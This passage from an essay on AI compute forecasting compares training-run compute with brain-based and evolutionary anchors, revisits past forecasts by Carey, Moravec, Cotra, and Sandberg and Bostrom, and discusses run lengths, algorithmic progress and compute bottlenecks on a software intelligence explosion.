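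*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 response to Carey, objects to the rates themselves. It argues that the computation needed to simulate a brain reflects the level of detail more than the amount of useful computation the brain does. A simulation of every chemical reaction in a pocket calculator would also need a supercomputer. The essay therefore favors estimates such as Moravec's 10¹³ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, which give a childhood total of about 10²⁵ FLOP at most. Carey agreed that simulations may overstate the useful computation by one or more orders of magnitude. This is a convincing reason to ignore the metabolome total when forecasting AI, unless the plan is to copy a brain. The objection is weaker against 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸, because the lower estimates are based on a few small parts of the brain that happen to be easy to imitate.

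An example in the same essay somewhat weakens the case for biological comparisons. By the essay's count, the Go- and chess-playing program AlphaZero used about as much computation as a blackbird that lives for eighteen years. One reader replied that the blackbird is far more impressive, since it copes with the real world and has only one life in which to learn the most important things. The author answered that training is more like evolution than like a lifetime, and that a fair comparison would be between the trained program and the adult bird. If that is right, childhood compute is the wrong total to compare with a training run. But evolution compute is far too high, since developers have trained very capable models with less than a trillionth of a trillionth of it by the highest estimate, or less than a hundred-trillionth by the lowest. A capable AI needs an amount of compute somewhere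 between the two, and biological comparisons do little to narrow that range.

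## How long each brain-based level would take to reach

Developers have already passed the lower brain-based levels. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, and one H100 chip can perform about that many. Running at that rate for the length of a childhood takes 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% of maximum speed, one H100 would need 45 years to do this, and 100,000 would need about four hours.

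Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 cost $490 million implies that a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. At that price, childhood compute costs the following:

| Assumed rate of the brain (FLOP/s) | Childhood compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2025 prices | Passed, at the latest, by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10²² | $17,000 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | $560,000 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | GPT-4, 2023 |
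| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | $67 million | Grok 3, 2025 |
| 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | $560 million | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
| 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10³³ | $5.6 quadrillion | no run yet |

Simulating a brain through childhood, down to its metabolism (the last row), would cost more than forty times the world's annual economic output. Each of the other rows would cost less than a billion dollars.

### Carey's milestone dates

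In July 2018, Carey predicted that the largest training run would reach the 10¹⁸ childhood level within 3.5 years, or by about the start of 2022. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The childhood level is about 3,500 times higher. On OpenAI's trend, compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, so the wait would be

0.97 × log₁₀ 3,500 ≈ 3.4 years.

Reaching the level took more than twice as long. Grok 4 came within about 12% of it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra passed it in September 2026, if the estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP is right. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces that estimate to Epoch AI.

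About half of the delay came before 2020. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero but used less than twice as much compute, an increase that would have taken about three months on OpenAI's trend. The rest of the delay came from slower growth afterwards. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.2-fold a year, getting from GPT-3 to the childhood level takes 5.3 years, compared with 3.2 on OpenAI's trend. Training runs would then reach that level in September 2025, between Grok 4 and Astra.

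Developers also had other uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs and would need at least 200,000 of them for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The researcher thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" to use about half the company's chips for three months, because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

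Under Carey's assumptions, with the error in his cost formula corrected, a run of this size would have cost $5 billion to $18 billion at the end of 2021. At Grok 4's prices, it costs $560 million.

A less precise forecast, in the March 2019 essay *On AI and Compute*, did better. The essay used a rate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain and predicted that a training run would match eighteen years of brain computation within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed that level after four years. The essay also predicted that if the trend ended, reaching the level for 285 years of learning could take a few more decades. That level is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same brain rate, and xAI's Grok 3 had passed it by February 2025, becoming the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend did end, but training compute kept growing much faster than hardware got cheaper.

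### What a childhood's worth of compute brought

Astra is the first known model above the 10¹⁸ childhood level. Carey expected a program at that level to match an eighteen-year-old's range of skills if it learned as efficiently as a person does and from similar data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve open problems. Very few eighteen-year-olds could do either. But Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. These are OpenAI's own figures. Martindale (2026) says in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that benchmarks suggest "many of the usual weaknesses alongside the strengths".

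OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may look back and say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, arrived around this time, with about this model. He also called the term grey and fuzzy, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which took his remarks from the *Financial Times*. Brockman has an obvious interest in the claim, and even if he is right, the match with Carey's level could be a coincidence. Astra's strengths and weaknesses are very different from an eighteen-year-old's, so its training hardly met Carey's conditions.

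Carey offered a second test that does not depend on the brain. He asked whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet, six years earlier. Anyone who thought it was further away should expect it to take more than six years. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and another increase of that size gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nesov projects a training run of almost exactly that size for 2028, so if he is right, the second increase will have taken eleven years.

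### The remaining waits

The time until a run reaches a given level, starting from the date when fast growth ends, is

wait = ln (level / starting compute) / ln (growth per year)

For example, the median of Cotra's biological anchors is 10³⁴·³⁶, or 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If spending levels off in 2028 after a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, the wait is

ln (2.3 × 10³⁴ / 5 × 10²⁸) / ln 1.4 = 13.0 / 0.336 ≈ 39 years,

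so a run would reach the anchor in about 2067.

The next table repeats this calculation for other levels and growth rates. As in the earlier projections, compute grows 1.4-fold a year if spending stays flat, 1.55-fold if spending or chip production keeps rising slowly, and 1.25-fold if chip research stops growing. The waiting times don't account for better algorithms.

| Level | FLOP | At 1.55× a year | At 1.4× | At 1.25× |
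|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025** | | | | |
| 285 years at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 9.0 × 10²⁷ | 7 years (2032) | 9 years (2034) | 13 years (2038) |
| Childhood, metabolome | 5.7 × 10³³ | 37 years (2062) | 48 years (2073) | 73 years (2098) |
| **From 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028** | | | | |
| Childhood, metabolome | 5.7 × 10³³ | 27 years (2055) | 35 years (2063) | 52 years (2080) |
| Cotra's median anchor | 2.3 × 10³⁴ | 30 years (2058) | 39 years (2067) | 58 years (2086) |
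| 285 years, metabolome | 9.0 × 10³⁴ | 33 years (2061) | 43 years (2071) | 65 years (2093) |
| Evolution, lowest estimate | 3.2 × 10⁴¹ | 67 years (2095) | 88 years (2116) | 132 years (2160) |
| Evolution, very simple neurons | 3.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 83 years (2111) | 108 years (2136) | 163 years (2191) |
| Evolution, highest estimate | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ | 120 years (2148) | 156 years (2184) | 235 years (2263) |

The first two rows assume that fast growth stopped with Grok 4. Starting from Astra instead makes their dates only about a year earlier at 1.4-fold growth, because Astra doubled the record in fourteen months and hardware progress alone would have taken two years to do so.

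Training runs will probably reach 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP much sooner than those rows suggest. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as Astra's, though he gave no date. With the same chips and duration as Astra's, that run would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly half the 9 × 10²⁷ needed. Microsoft's whole Fairwater site, at the speed Lee expects by the end of 2027, would take about two months to reach the full amount. No plateau has begun yet; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

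If the largest run grows 3.55-fold in a year, as in Nesov's projection, it gains as much as it would in 3.8 years at 1.4-fold annual growth. Each year the plateau is delayed would therefore bring every later date forward by almost three years. Using only a quarter of the largest system for the 2028 run would delay every date by three to six years, depending on the growth rate.

### Waits longer than hardware can improve

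Most of these waits assume that hardware keeps improving for longer than ordinary chips probably can. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the energy limit allows computation to become about 2,200 times cheaper than on the H100 of 2022. If the price falls 1.4-fold a year, it will have fallen about 7.5-fold by 2028 and could fall a little under 300-fold further. With flat spending, the largest run would stop growing around 2045 at about 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 1/400 of the metabolome childhood. Even if chips could become five times more efficient than the central estimate, the run would still be about 80 times too small.

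An older estimate of the limit is similar. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for large parallel computers. He thought that a dollar could eventually buy 5 to 8 teraflop/s for a year, including running costs, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year from 10¹⁸ in 2025, it would reach that limit in about 2041.

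If spending still grew 10% a year after hardware stopped improving, a training run would reach the metabolome childhood in about 2090 instead of the mid-2050s. The dates for evolution compute are even less meaningful as forecasts, because they would hold only if some other kind of hardware, such as reversible circuits, kept making computation cheaper at the historical rate for most of a century or longer.

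### Published dates for the anchors

In their 2022 projection for Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla calculated when the largest training run would pass Cotra's anchors. They gave the compute for only the median anchor, but their projected path implies just under 10²⁹ FLOP for the lowest anchor and about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP for the highest. The highest figure is close to the lowest estimate of evolution compute.

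| Anchor | Besiroglu and colleagues (95% range) | Plateau in 2028, then 1.55× a year | Plateau in 2028, then 1.4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 (January 2029–May 2038) | about 2030 | about 2030 |
| Median | August 2046 (June 2039–July 2060) | 2058 | 2067 |
| Highest | May 2072 (January 2057–June 2089) | 2095 | 2115 |

The dates agree for the lowest anchor but differ by 12 to 21 years for the median anchor and by 23 to 43 years for the highest. The starting point explains almost none of the difference, because starting from Nesov's figure for 2030 would make Besiroglu and colleagues' date for the median anchor only about a year earlier.

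The disagreement comes from growth after 2030. The simulation's median path grows about 2.2-fold a year from 2030 until it reaches the median anchor in August 2046. If it instead grew 1.52-fold a year from 2030, the intended long-run rate based on the historical doubling time of twenty months, it would reach the anchor in 2061. At 1.4-fold a year, it would take until about 2069. So about fifteen years of the difference comes from how slowly fast growth fades in the simulation, and about seven more from a final rate higher than flat spending would allow.

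Meeting the early dates would also take implausible amounts of money. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, a run at the median anchor in August 2046 would cost about $16 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP that year. A run at the highest anchor in May 2072 would cost about $29 quadrillion, more than fifty times world GDP even if the world economy grows 3% a year until then.

Under Cotra's own assumptions about spending and hardware, training compute would reach her median anchor later, in about 2065. This follows from her projected training run of about 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2050, with compute growing 1.36-fold a year after that. Like the other dates here, this one leaves out progress in algorithms, which she projected separately.

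Carey gave no date for reaching the metabolome childhood level, but wrote that it was likely decades away at the pace of Moore's law. On his assumptions, if a company's spending stopped at his $20 billion ceiling and the price of computation then fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, it would reach the level between roughly 2046 and 2102. The dates of 2055 to 2080 in the table above are well within that range.

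He also said that OpenAI's trend would have to end before reaching the metabolome level, though in his most generous case it only narrowly falls short. In that case, the US government spends 1% of GDP on hardware that has become a thousand times cheaper on top of its usual progress, and the trend ends at 5.6 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days. The metabolome childhood needs 6.6 × 10¹³, which the trend would have reached less than a month later. Correcting the error in his cost formula widens the gap to about eightfold, which strengthens his conclusion.

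### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

Forecasters once assumed that AI researchers would have to wait for cheaper hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that doing the brain's work takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of the time were within a factor of 100 of this, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

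The hardware forecast has held up fairly well. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips performs about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, just short of Moravec's level. However, most of that speed comes from units that only multiply matrices, while Moravec counted general-purpose instructions. On an H100's general-purpose units, $1,000 buys only about 2.2 × 10¹² operations per second. If that figure grew 1.4-fold a year from 2022, it would reach his level in about 2034. Also, nobody can buy a $1,000 fraction of an H100, and the price excludes the server.

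His economic argument was wrong. Developers did not wait for a $1,000 machine, and they now spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train one model. He had foreseen part of the reason, which is that a robot's training, unlike an animal's, needs to happen only once because the manufacturer can copy the result. He imagined factories training robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. If Astra's training run took a hundred days, it averaged about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a million times his figure for the brain.

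In Hanson and Moravec (1998), a published exchange about the forecast, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the fixed budget. He asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer. If so, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up. Or progress might depend on the most powerful computer that any AI researcher had. Modern AI companies have come closer to the second possibility by concentrating enormous amounts of hardware in a few projects.

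Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his forecasts had changed:

| When he made it | Operations per second needed | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a few billion dollars | about ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | supercomputer | about twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | about 2030 |

Over this period, his estimate of the computation needed rose a hundredfold, while the budget he thought realistic fell more than a millionfold. If the price of computation falls tenfold every five years, a drop in budget of that size alone delays a forecast by about thirty years.

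Moravec had reason to be pessimistic about budgets. By his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories replaced machines costing millions of dollars with workstations costing about $10,000, and the lower spending offset the gains from better hardware. Chess was an exception because IBM and other companies kept paying for large machines. Sevilla and colleagues found steady growth over the same decades, but they studied milestone systems, while Moravec was describing the computers that most researchers used. Compute can therefore stagnate for decades while hardware improves, if budgets fall quickly enough.

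### The 2008 emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom made the most detailed fixed-budget forecast, estimating when a $1 million computer could simulate a human brain in real time at each level of biological detail. They calculated one set of dates by assuming that processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary commercial computers, and another by assuming tenfold growth every 3.7 years, based on supercomputers.

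The supercomputer dates are each about seven years too early. They start from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, the speed of a machine called Roadrunner, but the roadmap gives Roadrunner's price as about $100 million. A million dollars would have bought a hundredth of that speed.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
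| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

The mistake is easiest to see in the adjustment for a larger budget. For a project costing $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. By that calculation, the project would have reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2008, when the world's fastest computer was about a thousand times slower.

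So far, the dates for ordinary computers have been more accurate. By those dates, $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2023, and a million dollars' worth of H100s exceeded that in 2022, even on their general-purpose units. The next level is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In late 2025, $1 million bought about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 16-bit matrix units, about an eleventh of that level. With 1.4-fold growth per year, it would buy 10¹⁸ around 2033. If the simulation could use only general-purpose units, that would take until about 2040, close to the roadmap's 2042.

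A larger budget changes these dates far more than the choice of hardware trend. Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would have a maximum speed of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough to simulate the electrical activity within neurons. By the roadmap's estimate, an ordinary computer costing $1 million would reach that level forty years later.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be easier than processing. They thought $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a network of spiking neurons by 2019. That much data would fill the fast memory of about 100,000 H100s, which cost around $3 billion. Ordinary memory is far cheaper but slower. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, while access time had taken almost nineteen years to improve as much, so they warned that updating everything a computer stores would take longer and longer.

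They thought that computing power and money for scanning brains were the most likely things to hold back large simulations. Attempts to model smaller brains suggest that a lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle. They estimated that a $1 million computer could already simulate a honeybee's brain in fairly coarse detail in 2008, and could simulate a mouse's brain with spiking neurons by about 2023. Yet by 2025, models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, could reproduce only some of its behaviours.

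## Longer runs, better algorithms and research compute after a plateau

The 39-year estimate for reaching Cotra's median anchor assumes that developers with flat budgets only wait for cheaper chips. They could also train each model for longer, which can save a few years, but only once. They would also keep looking for better algorithms, which could save decades, though researchers disagree about how fast algorithms would improve without rapidly growing compute.

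### How long a run should last

A developer that wants to finish a model by a fixed date has to decide when to start training. An early start gives the run more time, and a late start gives it better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. If computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, chips bought L years before the deadline are worse by a factor of e^(gL). The computation that a dollar buys over the whole run is then proportional to

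L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. They put g at 0.28 for GPUs, or growth of 1.32-fold a year, so the best length is about 3.6 years. A rival who started later on better chips would overtake anyone who trained for longer than that.

Anything else that improves over time gives a developer another reason to wait before starting a run, and its growth rate is added to g. Better algorithms shorten the best run length because a developer largely settles its training method at the start. Growing budgets also shorten it if the developer has to buy all its chips before the run starts.

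| Case | Hardware per year | Algorithms per year | Budget per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate, hardware only | 1.32× | – | – | 3.6 years |
| 2022 estimate, with algorithms | 1.32× | 1.72× | – | 1.2 years |
| 2022 estimate, with budgets too | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI's later update | 1.35× | 3× | – | 8.6 months |
| Plateau, algorithms slow down | 1.4× | 1.34× | flat | 19 months |
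| Plateau, algorithms stop improving | 1.4× | none | flat | 3 years |

The last two rows apply the same formula to a spending plateau. In the first, algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does. The limit of about nine months, which Epoch AI expects runs to reach in 2027, depends on rapid progress and would roughly double if progress slowed this much.

Longer training runs add less than the extra time suggests, because they have to start earlier to meet the same deadline. Suppose only hardware is improving, and a developer extends its runs from three and a half months to three years. Each run is ten times as long but uses chips that are 2.7 years older and 2.5 times worse, so it performs about four times as much computation, equivalent to about four years of hardware progress. If algorithms also improve slowly, extending runs from three and a half to nineteen months gives a 2.4-fold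 gain, equivalent to less than a year and a half of combined progress in chips and algorithms. Once runs stop getting longer, growth returns to its previous rate.

A longer run also costs more. A nineteen-month run uses 40% of a training system's four-year life, compared with 7% for a run of three and a half months. A developer with a fixed budget for the run itself would have to use fewer chips to train for longer.

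There is little evidence that developers choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the theory with data on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which contradicted only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. But the average run used a GPU that had been out for two and a half years and gave about half the computation per dollar of the best one available. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, said that new hardware and methods were too unpredictable to plan around. An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that an upper limit of about a year should still roughly hold. Competition would continue after a plateau, so runs might never get as long as the formula allows.

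The theory also assumes that a run is a single, separate project. Commenters on a forum version of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers routinely save a model's state and can resume training with better chips or methods. A developer might then keep training one model indefinitely, but the gain would be limited. If the compute devoted to the model grows 1.4-fold a year, its total training compute is at most three years' worth at the current rate, about ten times as much as a run of three and a half months would use.

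### Why small experiments matter

A developer's largest training run uses only a small part of its research compute, which is the compute it uses for research and training rather than for serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

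Before committing to a long and expensive run, developers can train many small versions of a model to decide which designs, methods and datasets to use. If research compute stops growing quickly, the largest run will have less computation than it would otherwise have had, and developers will have tested fewer ideas that could have made it more efficient.

Small experiments can also mislead. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and others advised training large models on relatively little data, advice that DeepMind's Chinchilla later overturned. Researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that correcting it had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the original advice. The error wasted little compute at the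 scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the waste grew as models got larger.

After spending levels off, a developer could still enlarge its final training runs by cutting back on experiments. Raising the final runs' share of research compute from 10% to 50% would make them five times as large, an increase that would otherwise take almost five years of hardware progress. But the share left for finding better algorithms would fall from 90% to 50%.

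### Linking algorithms to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had found that this time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

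Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is effective compute. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result with a third of the computation, A has tripled. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β describes how much harder new improvements become as algorithms get better. The equation has the same form as GATE's equation for hardware, with experimental compute in place of research spending.

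If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Suppose also that experiments and final runs keep constant shares of research compute. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. Growth in task length is then proportional to growth in compute, so halving one halves the other.

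Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in research compute makes the time horizon about 7.7 times as long. The larger training run alone would make it 2.8 times as long, and the better algorithms found with ten times as many experiments account for the rest. In the model, time horizons therefore grow slightly more slowly than compute, while at OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate.

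### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same algorithms, so any difference in their time horizons should come from compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

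The lines were close to straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between model size and data differed. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

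The measurements were fairly rough. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and tested Llama directly but less carefully than METR normally does. They also found that a gradually flattening curve fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. If returns to compute do diminish like this, a slowdown would cause much longer delays. For example, a model that can do one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

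The test also covers only the first equation. The algorithms were the same within each family, so the test provides no evidence about whether finding better ones requires more compute.

### The forecast and what has changed since

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plan up to 2030, as *The Information* reported it in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing as fast as in the plan's last year. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

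On this path, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

A strict plateau would be more severe. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, growth in time horizons would fall to 27% of its previous rate. A doubling that used to take seven months would take 26 months.

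Both inputs have changed since. Epoch AI's newer figures show OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold a year. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year, faster than the roughly 3.3-fold growth in OpenAI's earlier record. The newer spending figure includes compute used to serve customers, so research compute may have grown at a different rate. It is too early to tell whether growth will slow around 2028, as the plan implied.

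METR has also revised its measurements using an updated set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that time horizons on these tasks doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, slightly faster than in the original estimate, but every 131 days since 2023. If growth continues at the newer rate until 2028, AI will reach more milestones before the slowdown, and the delays should be shorter than in the published forecast.

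The faster trend is also a problem for strict proportionality. Growth since 2023 has been about one and a half times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as over the whole period. To explain this, research compute would have had to grow about sixfold a year, much faster than any of the rates above. Developers have probably found some improvements that did not depend on more computation. The newer tasks, or the choice of 2023 as a starting point, may also exaggerate the acceleration.

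### Staff as well as chips

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the main model for simplicity, a choice they acknowledge is debatable. In an appendix, they let algorithmic progress depend on both staff and experimental compute, with about two thirds of the weight on staff. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

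The result changes so little partly because compute growth also makes the training run larger, regardless of algorithmic progress. The effect on algorithms alone is larger. With the same weights, cutting compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year reduces algorithmic progress by 42% if hiring continues, compared with 73% if progress depends only on compute.

But a company whose budget has stopped growing probably couldn't keep hiring at that pace. If staff numbers levelled off too, algorithmic progress would slow by 85%, since two thirds of the research effort would no longer be growing. Including staff in the estimate therefore gives a milder slowdown only if developers can keep adding researchers, or AI systems that do the same work.

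Gundlach and colleagues' experiments provide another kind of evidence that progress depends on compute. Anson Ho and others had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the inventions they did not test would contribute less than another factor of ten.

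Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Together, switching to transformers and correcting Kaplan's advice accounted for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

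So some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may come from running a few inventions at ever larger scale. Under a plateau, much of that progress would stop even if researchers had as many ideas as before. But the largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. It also leaves out methods used after the initial training on text, such as training models to reason through problems. These methods may explain some of the recent growth in time horizons.

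### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result, and their estimates vary widely.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Cunningham and colleagues, quoting others | Initial training on text, small scale | 1.5× |
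| Cunningham and colleagues, quoting others | Initial training on text, largest scale | 2.5× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's text prediction, 2019–2026 | 2.5× |
| Tadepalli | Running a model at a fixed science-test score | 3.2× |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |
| Epoch AI | Progress used in its run-length estimate | 3× (2–6×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Progress implied by time horizons | 3.5× (2–37×) |

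The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the savings more directly, using newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the data were sparse and the paper calls the method unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model, including the stages after the initial training.

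Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate of recent algorithmic progress. But these measurements all come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they don't show how fast algorithms would improve after a plateau. The range of estimates for that case should extend well below threefold.

### Whether software could accelerate on its own

A much more optimistic possibility is that AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms would make them better researchers, so they would find further improvements sooner. If this loop is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating without more chips. Some writers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules it out by assuming that extra researchers, human or AI, have no effect.

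The main objection is that AI researchers, human or artificial, still need to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a version of this argument that borrows a formula from economics. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and compute. A parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute, and when it is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. With compute fixed and unlimited labour, the maximum speed-up is

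2^(1/|ρ|)

Estimates from other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. At −0.4, a typical estimate for manufacturing, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could not make algorithms improve more than six times as fast as they do today. The limit would be 32 times today's rate at −0.2 and about 1,000 times at −0.1.

Forethought gives several reasons for expecting a weaker limit in AI research. The manufacturing data cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to equipment, while an intelligence explosion would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. The data also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. And a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments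 on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed.

A critic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest model matter, and that better algorithms do not make more of those experiments possible. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken this reply. If much of the measured progress came from using the same inventions at larger scale, it could have stayed steady even while a shortage of large experiments held back new inventions.

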